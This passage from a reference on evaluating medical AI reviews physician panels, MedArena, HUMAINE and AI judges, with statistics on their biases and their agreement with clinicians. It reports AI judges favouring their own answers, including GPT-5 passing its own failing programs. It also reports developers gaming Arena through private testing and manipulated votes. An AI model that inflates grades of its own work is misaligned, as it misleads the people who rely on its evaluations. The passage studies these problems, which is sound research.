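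Part of this design is already feasible. Feng and colleagues released their data, so the 12 NYU physicians could rate the same pairs of answers. It would be harder for Feng and colleagues' evaluators to repeat the NYU evaluation, because the NYU researchers published sample questions and their rubric but not the full set of queries.

Twelve physicians would not give a precise answer, however. If physicians' personal win differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between panels of 12 and 149 has a 95% interval of at least

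$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{12} + \frac{30^2}{149}} \approx \pm 18 \text{ points}$$

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller panel. Two panels of 60 would reduce it to about ±11 points and require 41 fewer physicians in total, but one hospital system may not have 60 willing evaluators.

### Replacing the physicians with AI judges

Feng and colleagues made one comparison in which only the evaluators changed. They gave the same questions and pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked each to act as an expert physician and judge the answers on the same five dimensions. The AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. Win differences were also larger with the AI judges than with the physicians.

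| AI judge | Average Kendall's tau with the physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| AI jury | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by about 0.33. A judge that agrees with the physicians on the best system has at least three pairs right and cannot have a negative tau. GPT-5.5 and the jury must therefore each have disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one dimension. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last.

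A change of evaluators may also explain conflicting results on HealthBench. In the NYU study, three AI models graded the answers, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of 100, while the general-purpose models scored between 77 and 88. Feng's physicians rated answers to HealthBench questions too, but ranked OpenEvidence first. However, the NYU judges also used a rubric and graded older models, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the human panels.

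### Platforms that anyone eligible may join

Some evaluations have no fixed panel. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question and receive answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and sees the models' names only afterwards. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medicine but admits only clinicians, whose US credentials are checked through a national identifier or through Doximity, a professional network for doctors.

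By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, all since superseded. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o ranked highest. Most clinicians voted only a few times, while a small group voted often. The 66 possible pairs of models averaged about 24 votes each.

Wu and colleagues report that clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, compared with a few seconds for typical Arena voters. But experts don't necessarily vote on medical accuracy. Of the 153 votes that came with a written reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ratings little (the correlation was 0.96), although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first place to third.

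MedArena's top model also varied by medical field, with GPT-4o leading on imaging questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on neurology. The evidence for these differences is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with eight wins in 13 comparisons, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 82%. The results are also grouped by the question's field, not by the voter's field, so they do not show whether neurologists and cardiologists prefer different models.

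OpenEvidence is missing from MedArena because Wu and colleagues had no automated access to it. Doximity sells a competing product, and Doximity's chief executive co-authored the paper. Doximity's model is missing too, so the ranking does not directly favour either company.

### Criticisms of Arena

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's voters select themselves twice, first by choosing to use the site and then by choosing to vote. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that users of the French government's version tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also write short questions to test the models instead of asking what they need to know.

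Developers can exploit such a platform. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this error, but not any advantage the company had gained by learning what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the makers of the closed models more data.

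*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that a small number of votes can change the top of the ranking on Arena and on similar platforms in other fields. It also describes research in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million were enough to alter the leading positions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises another criticism, that voters reward answers that seem helpful, though they have little means of checking whether those answers are true.

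Arena's design addresses some concerns. Voters cannot see the models' names, so a model's reputation should not affect the vote, and the platform chooses the pairs, so fans cannot select a model in order to vote for it. Fans may still recognise a model's style, so researchers have proposed requiring accounts, limiting how often people can vote and screening for suspicious patterns. MedArena avoids private test versions by including only commercially available models.

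Arena's voters also change over time. Many of the models are fixed versions, so a shift in how people judge them cannot come from the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these fixed versions to study voters' standards, which it reports have risen. A general rise in standards, like one evaluator's strictness, should have little effect on the ranking, but it makes the share of answers that people find acceptable hard to compare between years.

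### Panels with demographic quotas

Researchers can use quotas instead. An early example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Its British and American samples matched the census. PRISM concentrated on controversial and value-laden subjects, where people could be expected to disagree, so it is a poor guide to how much they disagree about everyday questions.

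For the much larger HUMAINE study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They recruited participants to fill 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models at once, and then said which was better.

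Arena-style rankings usually give each model one level of skill, as if all voters had the same preferences apart from chance. HUMAINE adds an adjustment for each group. Let η be model A's advantage over model B for a particular person, made up of the difference in overall skill and the adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. The chance that the person prefers A is then

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

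where ν sets how common ties are. Suppose that η is 0.2 for younger people and −0.2 for older people, and that about 10% of votes are ties. Younger people then prefer A by 54% to 36%, and older people prefer B by the same margin. In a population with equal numbers of each, the models are level. On a website where 80% of voters are young, A wins by 50% to 40%. Petrova and colleagues avoid this by weighting the group adjustments to match the census.

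Rankings did differ between groups of evaluators, mainly by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average, so the age groups still agreed on much of the order. Some of the differences are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart.

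Even the top rankings differed by age group. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first among older people in both countries. A developer who relied on young volunteers could therefore choose a different model than a developer who sampled all ages.

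HUMAINE does not show how far Arena's ranking is wrong, because it also used longer conversations and asked participants different questions. Its quotas do not make it a probability sample either. Everyone had signed up for paid online research through Prolific, where Petrova and colleagues work, and the quotas did not cover education or income. The weighting corrects the mix of ages, but if older people on Prolific are more comfortable with technology than others their age, it does not correct for that.

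Members of the public also struggled to judge some qualities. They declared ties in 10% of their overall verdicts but in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Even a larger or better-balanced public panel would therefore be a weak substitute for clinicians in judging whether medical advice is safe, and health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations.

Evaluators from different specialties may also differ, but there is too little data to tell. MedArena's clinicians came from 106 specialties, with an average of about 15 votes per specialty. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence appeared in 742 comparisons across 30 specialties, or about 25 per specialty. If 40% of those 25 were ties, a lead of 25 percentage points would have an interval of about ±29 points.

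## How AI judges grade and which biases they carry

An AI judge is usually a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, found such instructions in nearly all of them. Some researchers also trained the judge further or gave it access to medical sources. The judges were most often OpenAI models, so a judge may well come from the same company as a system it grades.

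### One grading call

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, published the prompt for their nine AI judges, so one call can be followed from input to score. Their test set, MedQADE, consists of German medical flashcards with one missing term. Each call contained:

- a role: a medically qualified person with experience of marking exams
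- a rubric: an answer is correct if it is accurate and complete, and incorrect if it is wrong, incomplete or too vague; the judge should abstain only if it lacks the expertise to decide
- example ratings: for the vitamin needed for blood clotting, "phylloquinone" is correct because it is another name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general
- the question, a reference answer and five models' answers

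The judge returned one label per answer and a difficulty rating for the question, in a fixed format that allowed no other reply. A program can then count each "correct" as 1 and each "incorrect" as 0. A system's score is the average of these values over all the questions.

Each part of the prompt can change the judge's grades. A reference answer helps a judge that doesn't know the subject, but it may also lead the judge to reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Philipp and colleagues told their judges to use the reference answer only for orientation. Example ratings don't always help. When Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) added five physician-scored examples to one judge's prompt in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, the judge's agreement with physicians rose on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on consultation notes.

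The software around the judge can also distort or block grading. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, could not draw firm conclusions from an experiment with debating judges because their program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it failed to read a judge's first verdict. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had to use a different judge for one test after OpenAI's content filter rejected every grading request.

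### Three formats for the same answer

Take the question about Accutane and pregnancy from the beginning of this reference. GPT-4's answer warned of birth defects but left out what to do after a positive pregnancy test. Llama's answer told the patient to stop the drug at once and mentioned ending the pregnancy. A judge can grade these answers in three formats:

| Format | Question for the judge | What the judge must decide | Work left for people |
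|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | How well does GPT-4's answer communicate the risks? | How serious the omission is, and what separates a 3 from a 4 | Write one general rubric |
| Choice between two answers | Is GPT-4's answer or Llama's better? | Whether Llama's extra advice outweighs its other remark | Write one general instruction |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Does the answer tell a patient who becomes pregnant to stop the drug? | Whether the answer contains this advice | Write and weight criteria for every question |

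Scoring answers on a scale gives each system its own score, but different judges may use the numbers differently. Asking a judge to choose the better of two answers avoids that problem, though the better answer may still be dangerous. Choosing also takes more calls, since with eight systems a judge needs 56 calls per question to see all 28 pairs in both orders, compared with eight to score each answer alone.

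Yes-or-no criteria require the least judgment from the judge, because specialists have already decided what a good answer contains. Suppose they give ten points each to the warning about birth defects and the advice to stop the drug, and five each to contraception, pregnancy tests and the fact that Accutane is not an antibiotic. GPT-4's answer, which omits the advice to stop the drug, then earns 25 of 35 points, or 71%, and Llama's earns all 35. A physician who thought GPT-4's warning was sufficient would have given that advice fewer points, so specialists still disagree, but when writing the criteria rather than when grading.

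Writing grading criteria takes a lot of work. HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). At five minutes each, writing that many would take about 4,000 hours. Researchers can reuse the criteria for every new system, but a criterion cannot catch a mistake its writers did not foresee.

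### How a jury combines grades

An AI jury usually takes the average of numerical scores and the majority of yes-or-no verdicts. Write each judge's score as the correct score plus an error *b* that all the judges share and an error *e* of its own. The average over *K* judges is then

$$\bar{S} = S_{\text{correct}} + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

Suppose every judge is half a point too lenient and the judges' own errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation of the average of these errors is 0.35 with three judges and 0.06 with 100. The average grade remains half a point too high in both cases.

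Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, that falls to about 80.5% under the model Yang, Hou and Yang use.

That correlation is realistic. When Yang, Hou and Yang asked the same judge several times, they estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Estimates of a jury's accuracy were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than one when they allowed for the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors, probably because the same answers are hard to grade for models with similar training.

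A jury can still make a ranking less dependent on one model. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to people in crisis, uses the majority verdict of three judges. Replacing all three with other models left the ranking of systems almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.996), though the two juries may share some errors.

### Order and length

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. To measure this, researchers present each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Who Judges Matters* on judges from four older families of open-weight models. The judges chose the first answer 78% of the time, and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs.

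Random indecision cannot explain why a judge's verdict changes on more than 50% of pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. If a judge prefers a particular answer with probability *p* in either order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Researchers often count a pair as a tie when the winner changes. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

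Better judges are less sensitive to order. In the tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, swapping the order changed the winner in 32% of pairs with the weakest judge and in 12% to 15% with the MiniMax models.

Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer the 620 clinical questions that Feng and colleagues released, then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. Some of that advantage may be deserved, and the clinicians in the Rwandan study also seemed to favour longer answers.

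A cleaner test of length bias is to add text that contributes nothing. Yang, Hou and Yang padded answers with a harmless generic passage and measured a bias of 55% for the weakest judge and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

### How researchers measure self-preference

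The obvious measure of self-preference is how often a judge puts its own answer ahead of its rivals' answers. But a model that writes the best answers should win often. Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and compare judges:

$$\text{self-preference} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

Here *r*_own is the rank that a judge gives its own answer, and the other term is the average rank that the seven other judges give the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. Other measures gave different results, as these four judges show:

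| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answer higher than other judges did | Points by which it scored its own answer higher (0–5 scale) | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did but still ranked them higher, which can happen if it scores every answer strictly. Ranks are a better measure of favouritism than scores because this strictness does not affect them, but they do not show which judge is right. A judge that disagrees with seven others about its own answer could be correct, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting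 physicians' ratings.

The judges showed self-preference even when they did not know who had written an answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. One explanation is that models favour text they can easily predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave about twice as much probability to each word fragment in answers from their own model family as in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly linked to predictability, and more strongly linked to length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing.

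### The MedQADE study

Philipp and colleagues had five models complete 3,800 flashcards, which gave 19,000 short answers. Ten physicians all rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians rated each remaining answer, and the tenth physician joined in when they disagreed. Nine AI judges, all small or inexpensive models that have since been superseded, then graded all 19,000 answers.

On the 200 shared questions, individual physicians agreed with the majority of the other nine at an average kappa of 0.71. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' majority, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.62. The two smallest judges reached only 0.44 and 0.33. The best jury Philipp and colleagues found, a combination of five models, improved on Gemini 3 Flash by just 0.001, even though they chose and tested it on the same 200 questions.

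Five of the judges had also written answers. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with ratings of the same answers by judges from other model families. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B did so 4 points less often. In five of six further comparisons, judges also marked answers from another model in their own family correct more often, by 4 to 12 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct 6 points less often.

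This comparison rules out differences in answer quality as an explanation, but not general leniency. A judge that passes everyone's answers too readily will also pass its own, so some of the 8 to 16 points may come from leniency rather than from who wrote the answer.

If part of the gap is real self-preference, writing style is an unlikely cause, because the answers were single terms. Shared mistakes are a more plausible cause. A model that has learned a wrong fact will give it as an answer and then mark it correct when grading.

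The judges also rarely abstained. Seven of the nine abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and two of those, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a verdict on all 19,000. The two smallest judges abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, and their abstentions had little relation to difficulty. The typical physician's abstention rate, by contrast, rose from 2.7% to 13.7% as questions became harder.

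*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which none of its language-model judges ever chose "cannot assess". A judge that knows the subject has less reason to abstain, but Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the shared answers, and its labels did not indicate which answers a person should check.

### Leniency and answers under missing information

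A judge is lenient if it grades the same answers higher than people do. Whether a judge is lenient or harsh can depend on the task. In the tests by Buckley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 71% of the available points on one set of diagnostic cases, while physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%.

Afrasyab found leniency on a task where a generous grade could hide a safety problem. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models answered the shortened conversations, and the same four then judged all 200 answers. An answer was appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the answers without seeing the models' names or the AI verdicts:

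| Evaluator | Answers rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were significantly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the other clinician. The 18-point gap between the clinicians may reflect a real difference in policy. One doctor may want to ask questions before advising, while another accepts cautious advice that mentions the uncertainty.

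The deletions also raise doubt, because Afrasyab, a physician, checked the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 answers and judged that 14 were still answerable and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks. But when the analysis kept only clinical questions that lacked information, the judges' average lead over a majority of the three human raters (the two clinicians and Afrasyab) grew from 21 to 29 points, so faulty deletions do not seem to explain the leniency.

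Adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians':

| Rule for calling an answer appropriate | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four judges agree | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three agree | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four agree | 0.56 | 0.38 |

With only 50 answers, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, but the pattern is what we would expect if the judges share a lenient standard. Requiring unanimity makes the jury stricter, which brings it closer to the stricter clinician but hardly any closer to the other. Even when all four judges called an answer appropriate, the stricter clinician disagreed about one time in four.

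The choice of judge also affected the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate of overconfident answers (14%) when it judged itself, but the third-lowest (30%) when the other three judges graded it. To separate favouritism from general leniency, Afrasyab then subtracted how much more generous GPT-5.5 was than the other judges when grading other models' answers. This reduced its apparent self-preference from 16 percentage points to 11, which was not statistically significant by itself.

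### Why studies disagree about self-preference

Most of the studies found some self-preference, but not in every judge, and one found no consistent pattern:

| Study | What the judges did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranked eight clinical answers | All eight judges favoured their own answers |
| Awuni and colleagues | Chose between two answers to general questions | All four model families favoured their own family, by 3 to 8 percentage points |
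| Philipp and colleagues | Marked short medical answers correct or incorrect | Four of five judges favoured their own answers |
| Afrasyab | Applied one yes-or-no criterion | A modest preference on average |
| Pombal and colleagues | Applied HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria | Six of 12 judges favoured their own answers, four did the opposite and two showed no clear effect |
| Buckley and colleagues | Scored clinical reasoning with published rubrics | No systematic preference in three judges |

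The choice of models explains part of the conflict. GPT judges showed the strongest self-preference in the study by Ansari and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in Feng's, while Pombal and colleagues' two Llama judges were relatively hard on their own. But the choice of models cannot explain all of it, because some models showed self-preference in one study and not in another. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference in three judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own answers by 0.68 places when Ansari and colleagues had it rank answers.

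The grading format probably matters more. Pombal and colleagues had AI judges grade the same answers in several formats, using a test of whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they scored answers or checked them against criteria. Choosing or ranking makes a judge separate answers that might otherwise get the same score, so even a slight preference can decide the result.

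Self-preference also depends on the content of the criteria. On HealthBench, judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. Buckley and colleagues tested for self-preference on four tasks. In one, any answer that listed the correct diagnosis got the top score, so a judge's taste could have little effect. The other three covered diagnostic reasoning, management decisions and consultation notes, so the criteria can explain only part of the result.

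Objective criteria alone are not enough, however. Pombal and colleagues also had models judge whether computer programs would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Still, it had to work out whether each program would pass, so whatever misled it when it wrote a program could mislead it again when it graded one. A judge that knows the correct diagnosis from the start is less exposed to this problem.

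The standard of comparison can also hide self-preference. HealthBench has no answer key for its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five models from the same families as the judges. Any favouritism these models shared with a judge would have become part of the standard. The true effect on HealthBench may therefore be larger than the measured one.

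## How closely AI judges reproduce specialists' ratings

Some studies find large gaps between AI judges' ratings and specialists' ratings, and others find almost perfect agreement. When Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with the six clinicians who had rated answers to Rwandan health workers' questions, the best judge reproduced the clinicians' average score on only four of 11 criteria. In a study of simulated emergency patients, a panel of three AI judges disagreed with two physicians on only a few of 95 conversations about whether an AI doctor had given in to the patient's demands. The judges answered very different questions in these studies, and the researchers used different tests of success.

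### The comparison in Rwanda

The clinicians' ratings came from Rutunda and colleagues' benchmark of 524 questions, each answered by five language models and a local clinician. The six raters were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, selected by Butaro District Hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre to represent clinical judgment in frontline care. They rated the answers on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and demographic bias. Because the raters had discussed their larger disagreements, their final scores are closer to a consensus than to independent opinions.

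The AI judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, MedGemma (a medical model from Google) and GPT-OSS (an open-weight model from OpenAI). Each received the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length and wording. Williams and colleagues did not refine the prompt or train the judges, because they wanted to know how well the models grade without special preparation.

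They decided in advance how close a judge had to come. Let Δ be the judge's expected score on a criterion minus the clinicians' expected score, both estimated with a statistical model of all the ratings. The judge is

- equivalent to the clinicians if the probability that Δ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 is at least 95%
- lenient if the probability that Δ is above 0.2 is at least 95%
- harsh if the probability that Δ is below −0.2 is at least 95%

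In all other cases the result is inconclusive.

| Judge or jury | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to the clinicians |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient |
| Best weighted jury | 5 | Mixed |
| Jury with equal weights | 1 | Mixed |

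The paper's discussion section lists one criterion for GPT-5 instead of two, but the judges differ greatly either way. Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were 5.81 times the clinicians', and GPT-5's were 0.33 times. If the clinicians gave the top score to half of the answers, Gemini would give it to 85% and GPT-5 to 25%. Claude would give it to 47%, but that estimate was too uncertain for Claude to count as equivalent to the clinicians overall.

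A jury can offset opposite errors like these if researchers know how much weight to give each judge. The best jury took 45% of its score from Claude, 38% from Gemini and 16% from MedGemma. Williams and colleagues chose these weights to match the clinicians' scores as closely as possible and then tested the jury against the same scores, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new answers. Without any human ratings, researchers could only have weighted the judges equally, and the equally weighted jury matched the clinicians on one criterion.

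The judges also often differed from the clinicians on individual answers, although they agreed with each other much more than the clinicians did. Weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Repeated runs of the same judge had a kappa of 0.90.

### Demographic bias, length and authorship

No judge or jury was equivalent to the clinicians on demographic bias. The clinicians marked some answers down for it, while nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. These judges therefore could not find the answers that Rwandan clinicians would object to, though Williams and colleagues had no independent standard for bias and so could not show that the clinicians were right about each answer. A general lack of local knowledge does not fully explain the judges' failure, because they did not fail in the same way when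 rating understanding of the local context.

A test that compares averages can miss such a failure. Suppose biased answers were rarer and the clinicians' average score for avoiding bias was 4.85 out of 5. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have an average only 0.15 points too high. With enough data, it would count as equivalent to the clinicians even though it had identified none of the biased answers.

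Length and authorship affected the judges and the clinicians differently. The table shows the factor by which each multiplied the odds of a higher score, so 1 means no effect. "Longer" means longer by one standard deviation. For the clinicians, an answer from the evaluator's "own family" is one written by a person.

| Evaluator | Longer answer | Answer from its own family |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 |
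| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | Claude wrote none of the answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |

Claude came closest to the clinicians' average ratings but was far more sensitive than they were to the length of an answer. If Claude and the clinicians each gave the top score to half of the answers of typical length, Claude would give it to 72% of the longer answers and the clinicians to 55%. A developer could therefore raise a system's score from Claude by making its answers longer, without raising the clinicians' ratings much.

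All the AI judges except GPT-5 were too lenient when rating whether an answer included irrelevant material, but they were not similarly lenient about omissions.

The clinicians' preference for human-written answers was stronger than any AI judge's preference for answers from its own model family. This is hard to reconcile with the raw scores, in which the best model beat local general practitioners by 0.83 points. Perhaps the clinicians favoured human answers only over AI answers of similar length, or only over those from the weaker models. Some of the gap between the judges' and clinicians' ratings may therefore come from the clinicians' bias.

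The judges mostly did worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, than in English. The gap between a judge's average scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. It also grew by 0.10 for Gemini, though that change could be due to chance, and it shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The jury with equal weights hardly changed, because some judges became harsher and others more lenient. The clinicians rated 416 questions in English and a different 108 in Kinyarwanda, so part of the change may come from the questions rather than the language.

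### Other comparisons that found gaps

Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*, collected ratings from more than 400 physicians at several centres. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, these ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, describe the same results more favourably, writing that the AI evaluators' ratings pointed in the same direction as the physicians' but missed clinical and contextual nuances, and that AI evaluators could be useful for a first screening. These descriptions can both be true, for example if the AI evaluators ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the physicians but gave them different scores.

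AI judges can differ widely in how often they agree with physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, Buckley and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other (67%). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubric and agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. But Claude came closest to the physicians on emergency cases, with 91% agreement, and GPT-5 came closest on published case conferences, with 87%. A hospital that has validated a judge on one task therefore needs to validate it again before using it for another.

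Using a newer model as a judge does not guarantee close agreement with specialists. The judges in Feng and colleagues' study were more recent than those in the Rwanda study, but their average correlation with the physicians' rankings ranged from −0.20 to 0.47. The comparison with physicians is not yet complete for the even newer judges that Ansari and colleagues tested.

### Studies that found close agreement

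In two 2025 studies cited by Collaco and colleagues, AI judges did well at checking summaries of medical records, where the source text is available for comparison. *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*, by Croxford and colleagues, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between the best AI judge and human evaluators. This measure is 1 when evaluators give identical scores and falls as differences between evaluators grow relative to differences between summaries. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, by Grolleau and colleagues, compared an AI jury with a panel of physicians on whether summaries were factually correct. Agreement between the jury and the panel (kappa) was about 0.81, and the jury was statistically no worse than a single human evaluator.

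Deciding whether two diagnoses match is an even narrower task. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, an AI judge and a physician agreed on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most of their disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "pneumonia" matched a possible lung infection.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI doctors give in to patients who demand treatment they do not need. A language model played a patient who kept asking for opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for an ordinary headache. After ten exchanges, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged whether the doctor had given in, refused appropriately, refused badly or avoided the question, and the majority decided.

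Two physicians independently classified 95 of the 1,425 conversations. Kappa for whether the doctor gave in was 0.957 between the AI panel and one physician, 0.936 between the panel and the other physician, and 0.936 between the two physicians. The question leaves little room for interpretation, because a doctor who agrees to order the scan says so plainly.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, also found close agreement between clinicians and AI judges, in this case on how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation, on 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be at risk. The rubric covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, directs the user to human help, is supportive and respects the limits of an AI system. Clinicians and AI judges filled in the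 same 30-item form, with specific items such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts.

Three of six clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. Alpha between the clinicians' consensus and each AI judge was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which employs several of the researchers. The clinicians trained together and received feedback during the study, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less with each other and with the judges.

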